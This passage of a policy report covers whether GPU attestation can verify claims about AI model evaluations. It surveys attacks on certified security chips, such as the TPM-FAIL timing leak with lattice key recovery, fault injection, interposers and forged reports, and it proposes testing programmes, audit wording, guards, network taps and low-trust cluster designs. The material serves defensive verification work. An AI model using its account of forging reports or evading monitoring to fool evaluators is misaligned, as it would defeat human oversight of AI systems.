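A state could still break a chip that passes at 31. The highest time category starts at four months and the highest price band at €200,000, and an OC5 operation could easily spend that much time and money. A chip can also pass after a laboratory has broken it, if the attack was difficult enough. That rule is sensible for a bank card, which protects a limited amount of money, but a treaty verifier should treat 31 as a minimum and ask to see every attack that succeeded.

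### How certified chips failed

Certified products have also been vulnerable to attacks that their certificates covered. A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small security chip that stores a computer's keys and can sign attestation reports. In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019) tested a TPM from STMicroelectronics that held Common Criteria EAL4+ and FIPS 140-2 level 2 certificates. They recovered a secret signing key after about 80 minutes of measuring how long the chip took to sign.

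The chip used ECDSA, a common elliptic-curve signature method. For each signature, the chip picks a new secret number *k* and computes

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *d* × *r*) mod *n*,

where *h* is the hash of the message, *d* is the secret key, *n* is a public constant, and *r* is a public value derived from *k*. Anyone who learns a single *k* can solve the equation for *d*.

The chip never output *k*, but it signed slightly faster when *k* began with zeros. The team collected 40,000 signatures, kept the 35 fastest, and assumed that *k* began with at least eight zero bits in each. That gave them 280 bits of information about a 256-bit key. They then recovered the key with a lattice attack, a mathematical technique that combines this kind of partial information.

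The certificate's requirements explicitly included timing attacks, and programmers had known for years how to make signing take constant time. The evaluators still missed a mistake that outsiders later found without seeing the design. Moghimi and colleagues say this was the second time that Common Criteria evaluation had failed to provide the expected security, and they recommend an evaluation process that evolves continuously.

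EUCLEAK, disclosed in 2024, was a similar leak in Infineon security chips, including those in YubiKey login tokens. It went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest Common Criteria level. If each evaluation had independently had even a 10% chance of finding the flaw, at least one would almost certainly have found it. They probably all missed it for the same reason, so a verifier should hire teams that use different methods instead of repeating the same test.

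Both cases are relevant to the H100 because it also signs its reports with an elliptic-curve key. Anyone who can request reports from an H100 could time thousands of them and look for the same pattern. This would be one of the easiest useful tests, although a clean result wouldn't rule out leaks through power use or radio emissions.

### Setting a pass mark

A treaty may require a test to catch about 95% of usable flaws. Such a test is useful only if the verifier knows how good the testers are at finding them.

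A verifier can measure how well a team finds flaws by planting known ones in a copy of the firmware and counting how many the team catches. If the team finds all of 59 planted flaws, the verifier can be 95% confident that the team would catch at least 95% of similar ones. Finding all of 29 gives the same confidence in a detection rate of at least 90%. Real flaws may be subtler than planted ones, so a third party with a record of finding real attacks should design the planted flaws.

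The programme below has five tests. Their order matters because each team uses the previous test's results to decide where to look, although some of the work can overlap.

| Test | Who could do it | Time and cost | What failure looks like | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Design review with source access | Security firms, cloud companies, government laboratories | Four to nine months for comparable reviews of Intel's TDX | Untrusted software can reach a key or change a measurement | Two teams find no unrepaired way to forge a report, and both find the planted flaws |
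| 2. Fault injection and side channels on real chips | Smartcard laboratories, security firms, universities | At least three person-months; equipment from under €10,000 to over €200,000 per item | Testers recover a key or run unsigned firmware | Domestic audit: no attack scores below 31. Treaty: no attack succeeds at any score |
| 3. End-to-end forgery | Teams that have already broken host processors | Known attacks take minutes to hours; new ones may take months | The verifier accepts one false report | The verifier accepts none, even from testers with all the access its threat model allows |
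| 4. Imaging of sampled chips | Chip failure-analysis laboratories | Destroys each sample; high-end microscopes cost over €200,000 | A circuit differs from the reviewed design | Every sampled chip matches |
| 5. Open contest | Anyone, with a neutral organiser | A year or more, with prizes in the millions of dollars | Someone claims the prize | Capable teams make serious attempts and none succeeds |

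Before testing, the verifier should rule out hardware already known to fail. Any system that relies on a TDX host in the prover's possession will fail the third test, so spending millions on testing its GPU is pointless until someone replaces or secures the host.

### Reviewing the design

Reviewers need access to the GPU's permanent start-up code, the firmware of its security processors, and the circuits that hold and use the keys. They also need to see how the factory creates each chip's secret.

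NVIDIA would be reluctant to hand all this over, but it may not have to. ENISA's strictest category for design information covers material that only a few people may see, and outsiders usually review it on the developer's premises. NVIDIA could let reviewers work on its computers without taking copies. A treaty would make this harder, because experts from a rival country would learn how the chip works even if they took no copies.

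*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* describes a small test of one module of NVDLA, NVIDIA's open accelerator design. An automated AI workflow sent 31 requests to the module in simulation, and 30 reached other parts of the accelerator without any check on whether the sender had permission. The researchers don't call this an exploitable flaw, because a complete chip may block such requests before they reach the module. Reviewers therefore need the whole design, since a single module can look unsafe when the chip is safe, or the reverse.

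### Attacking the real chip

Testers can't learn from source code alone how a chip behaves when someone physically disturbs it. To find out, they can use fault injection, which means hitting the chip with a voltage spike, an electromagnetic pulse or a laser at a chosen moment. According to ENISA, this can make a chip skip an instruction or reverse the result of a conditional test. If a GPU skipped the instruction that rejects unsigned firmware, an attacker could load their own firmware and sign any measurements they chose.

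Side-channel testing is passive. The team measures timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions while the chip uses its key. Under ENISA's rules, the chip fails even if the team recovers only part of the key, as long as they can show that an attacker could realistically find the rest.

These skills are available commercially. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security firm NCC Group took on a request to reproduce EUCLEAK. ENISA places electromagnetic fault-injection equipment and high-end laser workstations in its €10,000 to €200,000 price band. Focused ion beam machines, which cut or add wires inside a chip, can cost more.

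Three person-months is probably too little for a data-centre GPU, which is far more complex than a smartcard. The vendor could speed up the work by supplying "open samples", chips on which testers can run their own code or switch off some defences. Testers can use these to find weak spots before attacking a normal chip. ENISA adds up to nine points for using open samples because a real attacker may not have them. A treaty verifier, however, should assume that a state could obtain them.

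This test should also include Rowhammer attacks on the GPU's memory in confidential mode, with patterns designed for that memory, because reusing patterns from an older graphics card would repeat the mistake that made ECC look safe.

### Forging a report from start to finish

A combination of minor weaknesses might produce a false result that a verifier would accept, even though an attack on one component may not. The third test therefore gives a team a complete server and the sole objective of making the verifier accept a false evaluation score. The verifier follows its normal procedure and receives genuine and forged reports in random order, without being told which are which.

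The testers should have the same access as the adversary in the threat model. For a treaty, that means owning the server for months beforehand, attaching devices to its memory, and using keys taken from other machines. For a domestic audit on a rented cloud, it might mean controlling only the software.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes an attack on AMD's Milan processors in which the verifier sees a valid signature and up-to-date firmware even though the chip has been compromised. The attack combines a flaw in how the security processor decrypts its firmware with weak access controls on the chip's fuses.

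This test can also expose mistakes that a review of the GPU alone would not reveal, such as the one TEE.fail exploited to use a GPU report from another computer.

### Checking that the factory built the reviewed design

A verifier also needs evidence that the installed chips match the design that reviewers approved. During manufacturing, someone could add a circuit that leaks a key or ignores a failed signature check. Baker and colleagues propose scanning a chip's layout and comparing it with the code that describes its circuits, but they list this as an open research problem.

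A laboratory would pick chips at random, remove the packaging, and photograph the circuits layer by layer. This destroys the chips, so the verifier can only check a sample. If the prover has altered 10% of a large batch, imaging 29 chips gives about a 95% chance of including an altered one. If it has altered 1%, the laboratory needs to image 299 chips for the same chance. At $30,000 per H100, the destroyed chips would cost about $870,000 in the first case and about $9 million in the second.

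Sampling is a reasonable check for changes across a whole production run, but it will probably miss one altered chip that the prover keeps for important evaluations. Imaging also can't find design mistakes, because a chip made faithfully from a flawed design will match that design.

### Inviting everyone else

An open contest can reach people whom laboratories would not think to hire. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies, intelligence agencies or entrants in a contest run by NIST could test verification systems by attacking them. NIST previously chose the AES cipher through a public competition in which cryptographers tried to break each other's designs.

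The organiser can publish a random number and a set of measurements for software that doesn't exist. The first person to return both in a report with a valid signature wins, so nobody has to argue about severity. The rules can also allow physical attacks, which NVIDIA's public bug bounty excludes.

The prize has to compete with what a state would pay for the flaw, and NVIDIA's $15,000 maximum is too low to do that. A prize of several million dollars would attract professional teams and still cost far less than replacing millions of H100s.

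An unclaimed prize is still weaker evidence than a clean result from the first three tests, because a state that found a flaw would keep it secret and the contest may have failed to attract skilled participants. The organiser should publish how many teams took part, how long they worked and what they tried.

### Designs that are easier to test

All of these tests would be easier if attestation depended on a small, separate module. Reviewers could read all of its code, and an imaging laboratory would have far fewer circuits to compare.

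Open designs for such modules already exist. OpenTitan, a project that Google and several partners launched in 2019, publishes the design of a complete security chip. Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, is a block that manufacturers can build into a larger chip, where it measures firmware and signs attestation reports. Anyone, including experts from countries that don't trust each other, can study these designs without a vendor's permission.

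ENISA's scoring puts open designs at a disadvantage. It adds up to nine points for developing an attack that needs closely guarded design information, but none if that information is public. An open chip may therefore need stronger physical protection than a secret one to reach 31 points. The secret chip's extra points represent little real protection against a state, which may already have stolen the design.

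A trustworthy module would not make the whole GPU trustworthy. The module can report which firmware started, but a flaw in that firmware could still expose the model. The manufacturer could also build the module incorrectly or keep copies of its keys.

A small module also makes formal verification more practical. Verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, took 20 person-years. At that rate, verifying the 34,862 lines that Intel added in version 1.5 of TDX would take about 80 person-years.

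AI is quickly reducing the work such proofs require. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that, in a project with its partner Theorem, Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found. Many of these properties may be much narrower than those proved for seL4. Anthropic's example is a proof that single-threaded test programs built from one library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Even so, a verifier could now reasonably ask a vendor for proofs about its attestation firmware, which would have been too much to ask a few years ago.

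A proof covers only the stated property, and it assumes that the hardware follows its instructions. A vendor might prove that its firmware never accepts an invalid signature, but a laser pulse that makes the processor skip the check would still let one through. The STMicroelectronics chip produced correct signatures while leaking its key through timing, so a proof that its output was correct would have missed the flaw. Proofs also don't cover interposers, Rowhammer or keys copied at the factory unless the model includes those threats. Proofs can replace part of the design review, but none of the physical tests.

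### When a pass expires

A pass applies to one chip with one version of its firmware. *Trusted Platform Module ST33TPHF2XSPI ST33TPHF2XI2C Security Target* (Collart, 2026) lists firmware 1.771 for one STMicroelectronics TPM, while the 2022 edition listed 1.769. When a vendor fixes a flaw, the old version is therefore unsafe and nobody has tested the new one. A verifier could accept an urgent fix for perhaps 60 days while reviewers check what changed, but a large update such as TDX 1.5 needs a full review.

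A new chip generation also needs new tests, even if the vendor uses the same name for its security features. H100 test results provide little evidence about the security of the encrypted links between Blackwell GPUs, which the H100 doesn't have.

A chip that passed can also fail later, even if the chip hasn't changed. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified by Germany's cybersecurity agency had to be recertified because they met the criteria only with updated software. ENISA's scoring allows for this, because once a certification body decides that an attack is well established, the laboratory stops awarding points for the time and expertise needed to invent it. TEE.fail's score would then fall from 15 to 5.

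Users can sometimes keep using an affected chip if they take extra precautions. For TPMs that never received the fix, STMicroelectronics' *ST33TPHF2ESPI, ST33TPHF20SPI, ST33TPHF2EI2C and ST33TPHF20I2C TPM 2.0 security recommendations* suggests replacing a key after a fixed number of signatures, before an attacker can collect enough of them. That would be difficult on an H100, whose attestation key changes only when its firmware changes.

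Time may be the hardest constraint. NVIDIA introduced Hopper in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026, so a programme with a nine-month design review and a year-long contest could finish just as the next generation arrives. Using the same security module in several generations would help, because testers could spend most of their time on the new parts. ENISA estimates that testing a product built on an already certified chip takes one to three person-months.

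## Deciding what to claim with today's chips

A verifier who has to accept or reject an evaluation this year can't wait for a test programme that may take nearly two years, but can still make a sensible decision by checking each component the claim depends on. If someone has demonstrated an attack on a component, this adversary could carry it out, and nothing outside the chip prevents it, the report can't support the claim, even if the other components have withstood testing. If nobody has seriously tested a component, the verifier can rely on it only by listing it as an assumption in the signed statement.

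The three cases below use the earlier example, in which model *M* scored 12% on 400 questions on host 217. In two of them, the host processor alone determines what can be claimed, so the untested GPU doesn't affect the answer.

### A developer's audit in an independent cloud

The developer rents an H100 and its host from a cloud company it doesn't own or influence. The cloud company controls the building, the hypervisor and the start-up firmware, as it does for an ordinary rented virtual machine.

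This arrangement prevents most known attacks. The developer can't attach an interposer, and it can't use Mior or Fabricked, which need control of the host. But it could still use TEE.fail by buying an Intel server, extracting the key in its own laboratory, and signing a report that seems to come from the cloud. The auditor should therefore accept reports only from machines listed in a register of those in the building. The cloud company should also say how many times the developer started the evaluation, so the auditor can check that no runs were discarded.

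Some risks remain. No outsider has published a review of the GPU's firmware or a Rowhammer test of an H100 in confidential mode. The developer would probably need to run its own code on the GPU to exploit a firmware flaw or use Rowhammer, so the auditor should read all the code before it runs. The weakness in attested connections could also expose the test questions.

Without the report, the auditor would have only the developer's word for what it loaded. With it, the developer could lie only with help from inside the cloud company or by using an attack that nobody has published. That is enough to accept the result, and an honest auditor could sign this:

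> Host 217 produced a valid report for the software we approved. That software recorded that the model with hash *M* scored 12% on dataset *D*, graded by code *C*. The cloud company confirms that it had sole custody of the host and that the developer ran the evaluation once. We know of no published attack that the developer could have used without the company's help. We have not tested the GPU's firmware, and we assume that the company is honest.

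### A regulator and a developer that owns its data centre

Here the developer controls the building. On an Intel host, it could use DDRop, which a register of approved machines wouldn't stop. A fully patched AMD host is harder to judge, because AMD has fixed or scheduled fixes for the software attacks that forged its reports. But researchers disclosed three flaws in AMD's start-up process in just over a year, so the regulator has little reason to assume there are no others.

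Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that TEEs may be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to attack them. That was a reasonable view in April 2025, before researchers published the cheap interposer attacks. These attacks need only one small device and a few minutes with the server, so they are much easier to hide.

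The report is still useful for catching honest mistakes, such as loading last month's version of the model. It also makes it harder for an employee without access to the hardware to change the grading code. But it doesn't verify the score against the company itself, and the regulator should say so:

> The developer gave us a report that passed all our checks and states that model *M* scored 12%. We have not verified the score, because the developer had physical control of the server and published attacks could let it produce such a report without running the evaluation.

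The regulator can do better at modest cost because an evaluation needs few machines. It could guard one server in a locked room from the day the server leaves the factory, which would restore most of the protection of the cloud case. It could also run all 400 questions on its own machines and sign the statement "Model *M* scored 12% when we ran it", a stronger claim than any it could make about the developer's run. Even then, it would need evidence that the developer's customers receive model *M*.

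### Two rival states

A state could use all of these attacks, and could also open the chip or pressure its maker. No published tests show whether the H100 can withstand such an adversary. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which rates the readiness of verification methods, says that governance-grade attestation on AI accelerators still "requires R&D".

The report adds almost nothing to a signed declaration. The state could publish the hash and the score under its own signature, and this would commit it to the same story. Even a failed report reveals little, since a competent cheat would make sure that its reports pass. The verifier should reject the report as evidence of the run:

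> The other state declares that model *M* scored 12%, and it has supplied a report in the correct form. We draw no conclusion from the report about whether the evaluation took place.

A treaty has to specify what happens to AI hardware that inspectors can't adequately verify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would require the state to power off such hardware, and inspectors would check that it stays off. This is crude, but it gives a state that wants to use the chips a reason to accept better verification.

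### Guards and enclosures

Guarding a server stops the prover from attaching an interposer if the guarding starts before the prover first touches the machine. But guards can take bribes. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, suggests choosing guards from diverse backgrounds.

A tamper-evident enclosure is a sealed box that shows marks if someone opens it. A tamper-responsive one detects the intrusion and erases the keys or disables the chip. For example, a fine conductive mesh in the wall changes its electrical resistance when someone drills through it.

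Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices on sale with the highest FIPS 140 rating, all from IBM or Private Machines. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and the cooling has to pass through or across the protective boundary. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break even the best current enclosures, though they can't estimate the cost per device. Against a state, an enclosure is therefore most useful inside a guarded room, where an attacker would struggle to work on it for long.

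### Checking the run from outside the chip

A network tap copies the data entering and leaving a server. In Cankaya's design, a glass splitter divides the light in a fibre-optic cable, and a simple device hashes the copied data. The device sends only the hashes to the verifier, and the prover keeps the data. The verifier can later demand the data matching some of the hashes, which the prover can't invent afterwards.

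Tapping the traffic during an evaluation establishes which questions went in and which answers came out, but not which model produced them. According to Baker and colleagues, taps are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the prover shares the key. Blackwell's encrypted links between GPUs, which protect an evaluation from eavesdroppers, therefore also make it harder for an inspector to monitor.

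The verifier can check which model produced an answer by running the declared model on the same question on a trusted machine. The answers may differ slightly even if the prover is honest, because rounding depends on the order of the calculations. Cankaya says the prover can make an exact match possible by recording the hardware type, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model.

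Sampling makes this practical for a live service. If 300 randomly chosen answers all match, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all answers are false, and 3,000 matches lower that to 0.1%. The sample size needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre. But sampling would probably miss one forged evaluation among millions of ordinary requests, so the verifier should re-run the whole evaluation and use sampling only to check that customers receive the same model.

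Analog sensors measure physical properties such as a chip's power use and temperature. According to Baker and colleagues, undeclared work might be detectable because the declared work runs unusually slowly or the chips use more power than the declared work needs. The sensors could help detect a large secret training run, but the effect of 400 answers would be smaller than the measurement error. Precise accounting might also need a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions.

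### Whistleblowers and interviews

Employees may know about cheating that no sensor can detect. Baker and colleagues propose letting them confidentially see some of what their employer told the verifier and meet the verifier regularly in person. A whistleblower programme could also offer them anonymity and financial rewards. In interviews, by contrast, the verifier looks for inconsistencies that employees reveal by accident.

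Both methods work better when many people know the secret. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, which suggests hiding a whole frontier model would be difficult. Forging one evaluation might take five people. If each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one did would be about 10%. With 100 people, it would be 87%. Automation may reduce the number of people who know.

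### Combining layers

Baker and colleagues group verification methods into six layers: security features on the chip, network taps, analog sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. A complete layer contains a method for each of the four verification jobs described earlier, from confirming declared work to finding hidden data centres. In principle each layer could verify an agreement by itself, with the others as backups.

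A prover will cheat wherever it is least likely to be caught, so extra layers on the evaluation don't help if nobody is looking for hidden data centres. A state could submit a safe model for an honest evaluation and run a dangerous one elsewhere. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the total.

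Layers are independent only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three layers each miss 20% of violations. If they are independent, all three miss the same violation 0.8% of the time. But if there is a 10% chance that one event, such as someone bribing the guards, disables all three, the combined miss rate rises to almost 11%.

| Methods | What they may share |
|---|---|
| The chip's report and a re-run on the same type of chip | A flaw or backdoor from the same manufacturer |
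| Network taps and analog sensors | The guards who protect them from tampering |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Employees who face the same threats from their government |
| Re-running and sampling | A record that the prover may have left incomplete |

Layers can also strengthen one another. Baker and colleagues point out that attacking the chip requires people to find the flaw or tamper with the hardware, and any of them might reveal the attack.

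### Adding a separate processor: FlexHEG

One option is to move the reporting out of the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small, open-source "guarantee processor". This processor would monitor the data going in and out, sign statements about the work, and optionally block work that breaks agreed rules.

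Like the small security modules described earlier, the guarantee processor should be much easier to test than a GPU. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a modified network card could serve as the guarantee processor, since data already passes through it on its way to other servers. Several guarantee processors from different manufacturers could also check one another's results.

The main weakness is the enclosure, which a state can probably break. Adding the processor to existing servers could also conflict with confidential mode, which blocks outside devices from reading the GPU's memory directly. FlexHEG is a better target for security testing, but that testing would still have to be done. It could be a large improvement on today's chips for domestic regulation, even if it couldn't withstand an attack by a state.

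### Doing without mutually trusted chips

Cankaya thinks rival states should largely give up on building an advanced chip that both can trust. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip during manufacture without changing its visible layout. Cankaya also quotes a nuclear arms control review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

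In this low-trust design, each state needs to trust only its own computers. At least three small clusters sit inside the prover's data centre, cut off from outside networks. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. The clusters all receive the same data, and a result leaves only if they agree. Both states can inspect the simple optical parts that control what goes in and out.

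If the states ran an evaluation on a machine supplied by the verifier, the verifier could believe the score. The prover would take a greater risk, because its model's weights would be on its rival's machine. Cankaya accepts that the design can tolerate practically no leaks to the verifier. The design relies on physical guards, and Cankaya describes its threat model as under-developed. Nobody has yet built one important component, a fixed-circuit filter that would remove hidden signals from network traffic.

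*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a network gateway based on a similar principle. The proposal does not cover undeclared chips, so finding hidden data centres would require other methods.

For a treaty evaluation in the next few years, this approach looks more promising than trying to repair attestation, because the states would have to secure only a few racks. It isn't ready to use, though, and a red team should attack a working version first.

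### Relying on commercial demand

Gloria Z is more optimistic about existing TEEs. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use them for private AI services, where a user's device checks the attestation before sending any data. An auditor could check attestations in much the same way. These services also give companies a commercial reason to publish their software, keep public logs of new versions and fix gaps in what the hardware measures.

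This demand should improve the software checks that matter in the cloud case. It is less likely to lead to fixes for the physical attacks, because customers can protect themselves by choosing a server in a secure building. That protection doesn't work when the building's owner is the suspect. Gloria Z also acknowledges that companies gain little from making their products secure against extreme adversaries.

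The think tank IFP argues that the market is unlikely to produce hardware verification in time. It proposes a three-year public research programme costing about $30 million, roughly the price of 1,000 H100s. The programme would aim for a prototype that works in realistic conditions, and industry would still have to turn it into a product.

### The cost of waiting for better chips

A verifier could wait for chips with stronger security. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build FlexHEG features into their designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful at the frontier. If manufacturers started now, the change would finish between 2030 and 2034. Testers would also need time to attack the new designs.

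An unpatchable flaw in a chip's permanent start-up code could force owners to replace chips early, which would be expensive. RAND's illustrative figure was $120 billion for 4 million H100s. At the same price per chip, replacing the 20.2 million chips in the newer estimate would cost about $600 billion.

Some flaws would cost less to fix. The best-demonstrated weakness today is in the host's memory encryption, and a server with eight H100s may have only two host processors. Replacing those should cost much less than replacing the GPUs, though the verifier would first need a processor that fixes the problem. The cost also depends on how many machines the claim involves. Checking one evaluation might take three racks, which would cost about $6.5 million if each held 72 GPUs at $30,000. Only a claim about everything a country's chips are doing requires secure hardware, or some substitute for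 it, across the whole fleet.

Retrofitting means adding taps, sensors or enclosures to the chips already in use. It would avoid scrapping working chips and waiting for a new generation, and some versions wouldn't need NVIDIA's help. Cankaya wants a retrofit to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For RAND's figure of 4 million H100s, those limits would be $12 billion and $1.2 billion. Nobody has yet shown that a retrofit secure against a state can meet these targets. The verifier would still need people to guard the equipment and access to the data centres.

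### Common errors and their signs

The most serious mistake is to treat a valid signature as proof of an honest run. The sign of this mistake is an audit statement that lists the checks the report passed but not who physically controlled the server.

It is also a mistake to assess the GPU without assessing the host. If a claim of "verified on an H100" omits the host processor and its firmware version, the auditor may have missed the easiest way to forge the result.

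Some verifiers will use a genuine attestation report as evidence about work it doesn't cover. For example, the claim that a data centre "runs only approved models" needs evidence about every chip in the building, which the attestation of one virtual machine can't provide.

The checks can also become lax as they become routine. Gloria Z warns that operators may ignore revoked keys or check for a signature without comparing the hashes. A system that has never rejected a report may be skipping these checks, so the verifier should regularly submit false reports to test whether it rejects them.

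People may also count layers without checking whether those layers depend on the same protections. A claim of "six layers of verification" means little if the same guards protect three of them.

If the parties haven't agreed before the first run how they will investigate a mismatch, verifiers are likely to treat every mismatch as cheating or dismiss them all as faults. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification first and moving to more intrusive checks only if the answer is unsatisfactory.

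It is also a mistake to reject attestation altogether because researchers have broken TEEs. People make this mistake when they object to attestation without specifying the adversary. The adversary matters because an attack that makes a report worthless between rival states may be impossible for a developer renting a server in someone else's locked building.
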